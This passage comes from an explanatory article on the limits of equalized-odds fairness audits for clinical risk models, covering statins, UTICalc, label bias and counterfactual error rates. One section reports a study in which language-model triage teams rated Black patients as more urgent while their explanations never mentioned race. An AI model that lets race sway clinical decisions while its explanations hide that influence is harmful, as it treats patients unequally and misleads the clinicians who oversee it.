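Here λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for one that leaves an ill patient as well off as a healthy one. If λ is 1 in the example, the single threshold gives group A 925 per 1,000 and group B 875, while equalized odds gives them 877 and 861. The gap shrinks from 50 to 17, but only because group A loses more than group B.

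Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that a model built simply to predict well could narrow such gaps by helping the worse-off group. They used records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British research database, to predict diabetes within five years. People with a risk of at least 15% would join a diet and exercise program, which the researchers assumed would prevent 58% of cases. When ethnicity was an input, the model raised the subgroup net benefit by 55 per 10,000 for Asian participants and 7 per 10,000 for white participants, narrowing the gap by 48 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Without ethnicity, the model underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their gain was 32 per 10,000 smaller.

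The researchers also calculated the effect of enrolling a random 5% of people. This policy satisfies equalized odds exactly, because everybody has the same chance of selection. It narrowed the gap by 25 and harmed both groups. These results are calculated from past records with an assumed treatment effect, so they are estimates of what the program could do, not observations of what it did.

### Equalized odds and statins

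Statins, which lower cholesterol, have been the main test case because doctors prescribe them at published risk thresholds. Until 2026, American guidelines used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors were to consider a statin when the risk was at least 7.5% and a high-intensity statin when it was above 20%.

Researchers at Stanford examined how an equalized odds constraint affects treatment decisions. They used data on 25,619 people from six long-running American heart studies and compared four groups defined by race and sex. One model had no fairness constraint, and a second recalibrated the first model's scores separately for each group. A third was trained with a penalty for differences in error rates between groups at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

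| | No constraint | Equalized odds penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.827 | 0.822 |
| Spread of false positive rates at 7.5% | 0.094 | 0.054 |
| Calibration error at 7.5% | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Calibration error at 20% | 0.006 | −0.236 |

The spread is the standard deviation across the four groups. The calibration error is the threshold minus the actual risk of people whose score equals the threshold. The penalty looks successful by the usual measures, since the groups' false positive rates moved closer together and the AUROC barely changed.

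But the scores no longer matched patients' actual risk, which the guidelines' treatment thresholds depend on. An error of −0.236 at the 20% threshold means that people with a score of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%. Somebody with a true risk of 35% could therefore fall below the threshold for a high-intensity statin. At 7.5%, the error was in the opposite direction, and people with that score had an actual risk of about 4%. The penalty had pulled the scores toward the middle. AUROC does not show this problem because it measures only how well the scores rank patients. In a simpler example from Vickers and colleagues, dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

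Recalibrating each group separately worked better at the 7.5% threshold, where the overall error fell to −0.001, but it also widened the spread of false negative rates from 0.020 to 0.038. At 20% it did not help consistently, and for Black men the error went from 0.033 to −0.071. The recalibration and test sets had only about 2,560 people each, few of them at high risk, so the results at 20% are much less certain than those at 7.5%. Even so, the 95% interval for the penalized model's error at 20% is well below zero, from −0.335 to −0.129. The study measured agreement with the guidelines, so its conclusion about treatment depends on how good the guidelines' thresholds are.

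### The larger study

Stephen Pfohl, who also worked on the study of 25,619 people, had earlier tried to train a heart-risk model toward equal error rates using records of more than 250,000 patients. Adversarial training greatly reduced the differences in score distributions by sex and age but had a negligible effect on the differences by race, according to the scoping review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*.

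In a 2022 study, Pfohl and colleagues asked whether training models with an equalized odds penalty would improve statin decisions. They used insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease or statin use. The ten-year base rate ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients. They trained models with five penalty strengths, then calculated each group's net benefit at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They assumed that a statin prevents 27.5% of heart attacks and strokes at any level of risk, a figure they derived from trials and the cholesterol levels in the data.

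Without a penalty, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest, in line with the base rates. Strong penalties brought the rates together but clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. The scores clustered around the average risk, so the model overestimated the risk of low-risk patients and underestimated that of high-risk patients, as in the smaller study.

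Mild penalties reduced net benefit little or not at all, and at the 20% threshold they may even have raised it slightly. The ordinary model somewhat overestimated risk in every group, and a mild penalty happened to reduce this error, which seems to explain the result. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to allow for miscalibration, no penalty, at any strength, did better than the ordinary model.

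This adjustment recovered most of the net benefit that the strong penalties had removed. But it also made error rates about as uneven as those of the ordinary model, or more so. A hospital using these models therefore could not have both equal error rates and well-chosen thresholds.

The researchers also tried training a separate model for each group, penalizing differences in AUROC, and improving the model for whichever group it served worst. None of these consistently produced more net benefit than ordinary training on data from all groups. They conclude that health-care audits based on equalized odds are likely to mislead.

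The study has two weaknesses. About 82% of the patients left the insurance plan, died or started a statin before the ten years ended, so the researchers had to give extra weight to the others. They also calculated net benefit from an assumed treatment effect, without following anyone who took a statin because of the model. The main result is still credible, because it agrees with the theory and held for every group they examined.

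Other work on heart risk also suggests that hospitals can gain more by correcting miscalibration:

- The old equations overestimated risk among American veterans. More than 20% of patients could have qualified for a statin under them but not under a model fitted to veterans' own records, according to *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients*.
- In a study of 4,830 people from several ethnic groups, *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* found that standard recalibration brought the old equations close to the highest net benefit they could achieve.
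- *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information* (2022) reports better calibration and higher net benefit for patients with kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis after researchers revised the model, mainly at higher thresholds.

### Do doctors still use these equations?

American guidelines no longer use the equations or thresholds from these studies. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, published in March, replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline and adopted a newer calculator, PREVENT, which does not use race. Khan and Eaton list the new ten-year risk thresholds in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. A statin is an option to discuss from 3%, and the guideline recommends a statin from 5% and a high-intensity statin from 10%. For people aged 30 to 59 with a low ten-year risk, a 30-year risk of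 at least 10% is also a reason to consider treatment.

The thresholds had to change partly because the new calculator, PREVENT, gives lower risk scores. Its estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, according to the guideline summary in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, which also reports that in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at ten-year risks of 3% or higher. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) calculated the effects of the new calculator and the lower threshold separately. Changing the calculator but keeping the 7.5% threshold would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group that takes statins or should be offered them. Lowering the threshold to 5% returned 7.4 million to that group.

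If doctors also apply the weaker recommendations, the total rises by 20.8 million instead of falling by 3 million, mostly because of the 30-year criterion. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) summarizes another analysis, in which eligibility increases by nearly 25 million.

The change affects racial groups differently. Under the stronger recommendations, the share of Black adults who take a statin or qualify for one fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points among white adults. Under the weaker recommendations, the share rose by 6.2 points among Black adults and 12.5 points among white adults. Diao and colleagues think the difference probably arose because the calculator no longer uses race, and they point out that Black adults are more likely to die of cardiovascular disease.

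Judging this change by error rates alone could be misleading. Recommending statins to fewer Black adults probably lowers both their true and false positive rates. If both rates were previously higher than other groups', as they were in the ordinary model of Pfohl and colleagues, the gaps would shrink and the new guideline would look fairer by equalized odds. Whether Black patients are better off depends on whether PREVENT estimates their risk correctly near 3%, 5% and 10%. Some will avoid a drug they did not need if the old equations overestimated their risk, but some will miss a drug they need if PREVENT underestimates it.

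### How much does miscalibration cost?

Poor calibration does not always lead to much worse decisions. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues averaged out the effect of race in existing risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The resulting scores were badly miscalibrated. For example, they underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer.

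Yet restoring race to the heart model raised net benefit by only 2 per 10,000 people, compared with 388 per 10,000 from using the race-free model at all. The decision was the same with or without race in 98% of cases. Most people whose decisions changed were near the threshold, where treatment made little difference on average. Across all three diseases, including race raised net benefit by no more than 17 per 10,000 for any racial or ethnic group.

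These results count against a rule that hospitals must always fix calibration first. They also help explain why a mild equalized odds penalty can be nearly harmless. However, Coots and colleagues assumed that the original models were accurate, and a race-free model that includes other useful inputs might be better calibrated than their averaged one.

### UTICalc

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares error rates with the value of decisions in UTICalc, a calculator that doctors already use. UTICalc estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. A child this young cannot provide a urine sample on request, so the doctor has to decide whether to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc recommends a catheter at a risk of 2% or more and, once the urine results are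 in, antibiotics at 5% or more.

The first version, from 2018, used race as an input. The third version, from 2022, replaced race with whether the child had had an infection before and how long the fever had lasted. The researchers compared the versions on a test set of 292 children with complete records. They measured the gap in true positive rates between Black and other children, which tests equal opportunity, one part of equalized odds. They also built a decision tree to estimate the value of the outcomes that followed.

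| | With race (2018) | Without race (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 44 points | 14 points |
| Children recommended for a catheter | 59% | 56% |
| Average expected utility (0 to 1) | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| Gap in expected utility between groups | 0.015 | 0.007 |

Changing the version greatly reduced the gap in sensitivity and left average utility almost the same, but many individual decisions changed. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a catheter recommendation and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that equal predictions do not always come with equal outcomes, and that auditors should examine both.

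The first half of that conclusion is sound in theory, but the study is weak evidence for it. Its utilities come from costs ($1,300 for an emergency visit with a catheter, $900 for a visit without one, about $24 for the procedure and $4 for antibiotics) and leave out pain and kidney damage. A version that withholds catheters from Black children can therefore appear to benefit them because it saves money. The decision tree also uses the chance of infection predicted by the version being tested, so a version that underestimates that chance leads the tree to underestimate the harm of sending a child home. The researchers repeated the calculation with recalibrated scores and found similar averages.

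The significance tests are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the fall in the sensitivity gap, which was twice its standard deviation, but a p-value of 0.44 for the fall in the utility gap, which was three times its standard deviation. The new version may have halved the utility gap, which would mean that the two kinds of fairness improved together.

### When should calibration come first?

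The argument for calibration is strongest when doctors read a score as a probability and compare it with a threshold based on benefit and harm, as they do with statins. A calibrated score also lets patients with different values use different thresholds. Pfohl and colleagues add that the recorded outcome must be equally accurate in every group and that the hospital must be able to treat everyone above the threshold. A common threshold is also appropriate only if treatment helps and harms each group about equally.

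When these conditions hold, a hospital should calibrate the score within groups and choose the threshold by weighing benefits and harms. If error rates differ between groups, the hospital should check the model, but it need not equalize the rates. For example, if a score is half the true risk in one group, that group's true positive rate will be low. An equalized odds audit may reveal this problem, which the hospital should fix by correcting the score.

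If treatment works less well in one group, even a perfectly calibrated score needs a different threshold for each group. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1% of people who take it and prevents 20% of heart attacks in group A but only 10% in group B. By the formula for preventive drugs, the threshold should be 5% for group A and 10% for group B. Equalized odds might also require different thresholds, but they would match these only by coincidence, because error rates don't measure how well the drug works. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues account for such differences by giving each group its own treatment effect and threshold.

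### Alert fatigue

A false alarm does more harm than one wasted visit if it makes staff slower to answer the next alert. One way to account for this is to assign more harm to each false alarm when setting the threshold. If fatigue increases that harm by 50% in the example with risks of 5% and 30%, a missed patient becomes about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold rises from 20% to 27%.

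The hospital would still treat everyone at 30%, with a net benefit of 7.5 per 1,000 patients in group A and 22.5 in group B. The equalized odds rule would now give −70 and 18, and the best way to satisfy the criterion would be to switch the alert off.

Alert fatigue can also limit how many alerts staff act on. The single threshold raises 800 alerts among the 2,000 patients, 240 of them for patients who are ill. The equalized odds rule raises about 940, 218 of them for ill patients. If the response team can act on only 800 of these and picks them at random, it reaches about 186 ill patients. Fatigue makes equalized odds less attractive here because the rule adds false alarms overall. It would make equalized odds more attractive if the correction removed false alarms, for instance by improving a score that had been inaccurate for one group.

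### A fixed number of beds

Scarcity changes the problem more. If the hospital has only 400 treatment places for the 800 patients at 30% risk, it can no longer make the best decisions for each group, and treating one patient leaves one fewer place for the others.

| Rule for 400 places | Places for A and B | Ill patients treated | True positive rates, A and B | False positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
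| Random draw among high-risk patients | 100 and 300 | 120 | 30% and 45% | 8% and 26% |
| Equal opportunity | 133 and 267 | 120 | 40% and 40% | 10% and 23% |
| Equalized odds | 194 and 206 | 93 | 31% and 31% | 18% and 18% |

With the limit of 400 places, equal opportunity no longer reduces the overall benefit of treatment. All 800 candidates have the same 30% risk, so the hospital treats 120 ill patients however it divides the places among them. Without the limit, equal true positive rates would have meant refusing patients who should have been treated or treating some who should not. Full equalized odds still leads to substantially fewer ill patients being treated, because it gives 108 of the 400 places to patients at 5% risk while more than 500 patients at 30% risk go untreated.

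Real patients differ in risk, so moving places between groups usually reduces the total benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated the size of this loss for lung cancer screening. At the usual threshold of 1.5%, their model selected 4.8% of people for a scan. They then allowed scans for only 3% and tried different thresholds for people in the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the most efficient combinations, total benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. With a cap of 1%, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8. A health service could thus direct more scans to deprived areas with little loss of total benefit, and it could choose the thresholds by the benefit they bring, without equalizing any error rate.

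Scarcity also makes miscalibration more harmful. When Coots and colleagues supposed that only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, the risk cutoff rose to 12%, well above the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so a wrong score could deny the drug to somebody who would clearly benefit. Under this limit, including race in the model raised net benefit among Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, on top of about 533 from the race-free model. A hospital that rations care therefore has more reason both to consider how it shares places between groups and to make sure that a given score means the same risk in each group.

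## What kinds of unfairness can it not detect?

An equalized odds audit needs only each patient's group, the recorded outcome and whether the model flagged the patient. The result can mislead if the recorded outcome is wrong, if treatment has changed it, or if some patients never entered the data. Even with perfect records, group averages can hide differences in how well the model works for people within a group.

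### When the records are wrong

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in group A are ill, but doctors have diagnosed only 100 of them. An alert flags 80 of the diagnosed patients and 20 of the undiagnosed ones. An auditor who has only the diagnoses counts 80 true positives among 100 ill patients, a sensitivity of 80%. The true sensitivity is 100 out of 200, or 50%. In group B, 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, doctors have diagnosed all of them, and the alert flags 160, or 80%. In each group, the alert also flags 80 of the 800 patients who are well.

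| | Group A, by the records | Group A, in truth | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 100 | 160 |
| Well and flagged | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 44% | 56% | 67% |

Measured against the records, the alert comes within about one percentage point of equalized odds, but its true sensitivity is 30 points lower in group A. If a hospital tried to close the remaining one-point gap by reducing false alarms in group A, it would have to cancel flags for patients recorded as healthy, and one in five of those patients is actually ill.

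Wrong records can also make a fair alert look unfair. If the alert had flagged 80 of the 100 undiagnosed patients, its true error rates would be the same in both groups. The auditor would count those 80 patients as false alarms and report a false positive rate of 18% in group A and 10% in group B.

Rajkomar and colleagues use the term label bias for an outcome that does not mean the same thing for all patients because disparities in care have affected it. In one of their examples, a model trained on doctors' past decisions identifies which emergency patients with chest pain should trigger a call to the cardiac catheterization team, which passes a thin tube into the heart or its arteries. If doctors sent African American women for the procedure too rarely compared with white men, the records of who had it do not reliably identify who needed it.

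Suppose 200 of these women needed the procedure and doctors sent only 100 of them for it. A model that reproduced the doctors' decisions exactly would have a measured true positive rate of 100% and no false positives in any group. It would satisfy equalized odds and still miss half of the women who needed the procedure. Equalized odds accepts a perfect predictor, which is an advantage only when the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict.

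Rajkomar and colleagues suggest that equal allocation may be preferable here. The hospital would lower the threshold for African American women until the model called the team at the same rate for every group. This avoids relying on the biased records, but it makes sense only if the groups need the procedure about equally often. Rajkomar and colleagues add that it could cause more unneeded calls, or change little if clinicians dismissed the model's advice.

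### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found label bias in a commercial algorithm of a type that affects millions of patients. Health systems used the algorithm to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. The key assumption of such a program, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But the algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care rather than how ill they were.

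Health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients because access to care is unequal, so a Black patient and a white patient with the same predicted cost are unlikely to be equally ill. The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Assuming a fixed number of places, the bias reduced the number of Black patients selected by about 62%.

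The figure of 46.5% is what the share would be if the disparity were gone entirely. Replacing cost with a measure of illness should move the share toward that figure, but how far depends on the new measure. A count of diagnoses, for instance, would still understate need in a group whose illnesses doctors often miss.

Cost had looked like a good stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. An audit that used high cost as the outcome could have found equal error rates, and a check of calibration against cost could have found no problem either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had separate information about patients' health. A hospital can do the same kind of check by using laboratory results or having clinicians review a sample of charts.

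### Two scenarios with identical statistics

Even with accurate records, an auditor cannot always tell whether a model is unfair. Hardt and colleagues construct two scenarios in which the auditor would see exactly the same data, although the model uses group membership in one and only a real cause of the outcome in the other. Their examples concern lending, insurance and criminal justice, but the same mathematics applies to a clinical version.

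Half of the patients are in group A, where 88% are ill, and half are in group B, where 12% are. In the first scenario, a blood test averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in well ones, with a standard deviation of 1, whatever their group. The most accurate score adds a point to the test result for patients in group A and subtracts a point for those in group B. The estimated chance of illness for a patient with a test result of 0 is then 88% in group A and 12% in group B.

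In the second scenario, a patient's risk depends only on exposure to a toxin, and people in group A have been exposed to more of it on average. The most accurate score is the level of exposure. Two patients with the same exposure get the same score, whichever group they belong to.

In both scenarios, the chance that a patient with score s is ill is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2s)).

Hardt and colleagues also choose the distribution of the cause, here exposure, so that the scores in each group are spread out exactly as in the first scenario. Group, outcome and score therefore have the same joint distribution in both. If the hospital flags everyone with a score above 0, which corresponds to a risk of 50%, the distributions imply these results in either scenario:

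| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |

Both scores violate equalized odds by the same margin, and both are perfectly calibrated. No other test that uses only group, outcome and score can distinguish the scenarios either. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious.

The correction is also the same in both cases. Subtracting a point in group A and adding one in group B gives both groups a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. In the first case, this removes group membership from the score and leaves only the blood test. In the second, it adds group membership to a score that had ignored it, so patients with equal exposure no longer get equal scores. Hardt and colleagues compare the second case to affirmative action and defend it with their argument about incentives. That argument is weaker when the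 score determines treatment and the original score already gave each patient's true risk.

Giving the auditor the blood test and exposure data would not help much. Exposure could always equal the test result plus or minus the group's point, and then either causal account would fit the data. The auditor would need other evidence, such as laboratory research on whether the toxin causes the disease.

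### When treatment changes the outcome

A deterioration alert is supposed to prevent the event it predicts. If the response team reaches a flagged patient in time, so the patient never needs intensive care, an auditor sees a flag but no outcome in the records and counts the alert as a false alarm.

Suppose that each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without help. In each group, the alert flags 80 of those 100 patients and 90 of the other 900. The team keeps 40 of the 80 out of intensive care in group A, but none in group B, whose wards are short of staff.

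| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded transfers to intensive care | 60 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Flagged, with no transfer recorded | 130 | 90 |
| True positive rate, by the records | 67% | 80% |
| False positive rate, by the records | 14% | 10% |
| True positive rate, had nobody intervened | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, had nobody intervened | 10% | 10% |

The alert looks worse in group A only because those patients received better care. Correcting the apparent gap by post-processing would make the alert less accurate in group B, whose patients already received worse care.

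Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, found this effect in simulated data on 100,000 people. Treatment cut the chance of a bad outcome by 90%, and 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. The original score had equal error rates when measured against what would have happened without treatment. The researchers then post-processed the score to equalize its error rates on the recorded outcomes. The table gives generalized error rates, which are based on average scores.

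| | More-treated group, before and after | Less-treated group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, recorded outcomes | 58% → 63% | 56% → 63% |
| False positive rate, recorded outcomes | 39% → 35% | 39% → 35% |
| False negative rate, without treatment | 50% → 58% | 50% → 64% |
| False positive rate, without treatment | 33% → 30% | 33% → 34% |

The correction removed a two-point gap in the recorded data but created a six-point gap in the error rate that matters for deciding whom to treat, leaving the less-treated group worse off. Coston and colleagues also prove that equal error rates for recorded outcomes carry over to outcomes without treatment only under a balance condition. That condition would hold if, among other things, the groups had the same base rates and the same chance of treatment, which is unlikely in practice.

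A model trained on such records can also underestimate the risk of people whom an intervention helped. Coston and colleagues found this problem in more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff investigated about half of the calls. If a model trained on recorded outcomes had selected the same share of calls, it would have included just over half of the cases in which social workers later placed the child outside the home. A model trained to predict what would happen without an investigation would have included 73% of them.

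### Counterfactual equalized odds

The proposed remedy is to replace the recorded outcome in the definition with Y⁰, the outcome that the patient would have had without treatment:

P(flag | Y⁰ = y, group A) = P(flag | Y⁰ = y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Counterfactual equalized odds requires the model to flag the same share of patients in every group among those who need treatment, and likewise among those who would do well without it.

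*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) extends the linear program of Hardt and colleagues to this criterion. The extended version can allow small gaps between groups. Fitting it also requires data on past treatment and on the characteristics that influenced that treatment.

Mishler and colleagues use tutoring to explain why the change matters. In their simulation, 60% of the minority students who would fail without a tutor already have one, compared with 40% in the majority. A model that predicts recorded failures has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If tutoring always worked, their assumptions imply that the model would identify only 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students. A school that assigned tutors by the model would then help a smaller share of those minority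 students than the 60% who had tutors before.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so auditors have to estimate it from similar patients who went untreated. If doctors treat three out of four patients of a certain kind, the untreated one counts four times in the calculation. The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Consistency: an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the one the patient would have had without treatment, and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This could fail if the response team's visit to one bed delays its visit to the next.
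- Positivity: every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. This fails for patients who are so ill that doctors always act.
- No unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, group and model output, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. This fails if nurses call for help because a patient looks worse than the chart suggests.

The data cannot confirm the third assumption. Mishler and colleagues consider it more plausible where the model's output largely determines who gets treatment. It seems doubtful on a hospital ward, where staff also act on what they see, so an auditor should report how much the results change if the assumption is wrong. The ordinary audit avoids these assumptions but is no safer. If it is meant to show whom the alert fails to help, it in effect assumes that treatment changed nothing.

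### Patients missing from the data

Error rates describe only the patients in the records. Suppose two groups each contain 100 severely ill people and 100 mildly ill ones, and an alert would flag 90% of the severe cases and 50% of the mild ones. In group A, the hospital admits all 200, so the alert's sensitivity is 70%. In group B, the emergency department sends the mild cases home, so the records contain only the severe ones and the sensitivity is 90%.

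In the audit, the alert then appears to work better for group B, although only 45% of all ill people in that group receive an alert, compared with 70% in group A. If the hospital equalized the measured rates by making the alert less sensitive in group B, even fewer ill people in that group would receive one.

Correcting a model does not solve this problem if the developer fits the correction to the same incomplete data. Coston and colleagues describe earlier research in which fairness corrections did not achieve parity in settings such as lending, where nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Rajkomar and colleagues raise the broader possibility that a hospital system might introduce a model mainly where protected groups do not seek care. Error rates could be equal across groups at a private practice that charges a membership fee, while patients at a safety-net clinic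 get no benefit from the model.

### Groups within groups

An audit by race and a separate audit by sex can both find equal rates while the model treats particular combinations very differently. Here each of the four groups has 100 ill patients:

| Ill patients flagged | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 75% |
| White | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 75% |
| Both | 75% | 75% | 75% |

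Broad categories can hide differences in the same way. An alert that catches 80 of 100 ill Asian patients may catch 72 of 80 in one community and 8 of 20 in another. Rajkomar and colleagues define cohort bias as relying on traditional or easily measured groups without considering finer ones. Non-demographic groups can be neglected too. For example, Rajkomar and colleagues note that a model may miss deterioration in patients under contact isolation, because staff record these patients' vital signs less often.

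In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) combine the check for intersecting groups with counterfactual error rates. In a simulation, they steadily increased the false negative rate of the smallest of four groups. A measure based on one characteristic at a time understated the growing gap, because the smallest group's patients made up little of each broader group. An average over all pairs of the four groups showed the gap more clearly.

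They then examined a model that a large health system in the American Midwest had used to identify COVID-19 patients at high risk of severe disease. The audit covered 3,519 patients in six groups, defined by two age bands and three racial categories. They counted transfer to a dedicated COVID-19 hospital as the treatment, and death or readmission within 30 days as the outcome. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, both the average gap and the largest gap indicated unfairness. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with further differences by race within each age band.

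The same audit also had too little data for some combinations of characteristics. Only 14% of the patients were Black, and about half of all patients were 54 or younger. For younger Black patients, there were too few suitable cases to calculate a confidence interval for the false negative rate. Each characteristic an auditor adds divides the data further, so it is sensible to decide in advance which combinations matter most for the model.

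Wastvedt and colleagues allow for chance gaps in small groups by shuffling the group labels many times and comparing the observed gaps with those in the shuffled data. Their test starts by assuming that the model exceeds the tolerance, so a shortage of data does not count as evidence of fairness. *FairLogue* (2026) describes a toolkit for clinical models that includes a similar comparison with a hypothetical fair model.

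### One patient, two versions

Group averages can also fail to show that a model would treat the same patient differently if the chart gave a different race. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang tested this in October 2026 with teams of language models that performed emergency triage. They wrote several versions of each of 120 real emergency cases, identical except for a word such as "Black" or "White". In each team, five copies of one model answered independently, discussed the case over two rounds and then agreed on an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

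The researchers tried five models and four patterns of communication, making 20 set-ups. In all 20, the Black version received more urgent triage on average than the white version. The differences were small, at 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, but consistent. The researchers ran each set-up three times, and the Black version received more urgent triage on average in 57 of the 60 runs. The averages were equal in the other three.

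Accuracy by race gave little sign of this. For 60 of the cases, the researchers had the level assigned in the hospital's records. The teams' average distance from that level was between 0.7 and 1.0, and it differed between the Black and white versions by at most 0.044 in any set-up. Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems would count as unbiased under a fairness criterion based on accuracy.

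That conclusion needs some care, because 0.044 is about as large as many of the triage gaps. It looks negligible only beside the much larger errors the teams made on every version, and comparing two versions of the same case removes most of that noise. Average error also counts triage that is too urgent and triage that is not urgent enough as equally wrong, so a shift toward urgency can bring one case closer to the correct level and push another past it. The number of decisions more urgent than the hospital's did differ by race, from 7 against 0 for one model to 14 against 2 for another.

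Averages understate the effect of race even more when differences in opposite directions cancel out. In one set-up, the Black version received the more urgent decision in 20 of about 360 pairs and the white version in 13. Race changed the decision in 33 pairs, or 9%, but the average gap reflects only the difference of seven.

The experiment is weaker evidence against equalized odds, because the researchers did not calculate true or false positive rates. Both versions describe the same patients, so the base rates are identical. If a level of 1 or 2 counts as a flag and one version gets more flags, at least one of those rates must differ between the versions. An audit of these matched versions might have found the problem, but an ordinary audit compares different people, who differ in much more than race. With 200 ill patients in each group and a true positive rate of 80%, the difference between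 the groups' true positive rates has a standard error of 4 percentage points from chance, which is enough to obscure effects of this size.

Telling the model that combined the team's answers to ignore race, or removing race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because those answers already reflected race. Removing race from every copy's input did eliminate the gap, as it must when the versions become identical, and accuracy stayed about the same. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their answers, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race.

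All the cases came from one emergency department, and the models were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in newer systems. A hospital can run the same test on its own system by changing the stated race and comparing the decisions. But the test measures only the effect of what the hospital changes, so a model that never receives a patient's race will pass automatically. The length-of-stay model in Chicago, for example, would pass if it used ZIP codes but not race.

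## Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

An audit may find that a hospital's model misses a larger share of ill patients in one group than in another, even when the hospital has accurate records and enough patients in every group. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether such a gap is unfair in itself or only a reason to look for unfairness elsewhere. Cancer screening and the allocation of scarce treatments help to test their arguments. In screening, a missed tumor is the main harm, and the hospital can scan everyone it considers worth scanning. When a treatment is scarce, giving it to one patient leaves another without it.

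### Equal need, equal claim

Suppose two women from different racial groups have the same early tumor. They need a scan equally, however common cancer is in each group. If a screening model finds 80% of the tumors in one group and 60% in the other, women with equal needs have had unequal chances of getting help. This is the moral idea behind the name "equal opportunity". Similarly, healthy women have an equal claim to be spared a needless biopsy. In *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, McNamara (2019) applies the argument to groups, writing that equalized odds is appealing because it keeps mistakes from falling disproportionately on one group.

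Predictive parity does not express this claim, because a woman whose tumor goes undetected gains nothing from flags being equally reliable in both groups. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues more generally that predictive accuracy bears on what people should believe, while fairness mostly concerns what they do. In one example, a doctor thinks a baby who was in a house with a bat is very unlikely to have rabies, but recommends shots because a missed case would be fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that a man threw a punch. The juror should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

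If the right action depends on how harmful each error is, fair treatment should mean weighing the errors in the same way for everyone. Juries would be unfair if they convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Hellman points out that these juries would tolerate more wrongful convictions for each wrongful acquittal when the defendant was Black, and therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. For COMPAS, this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

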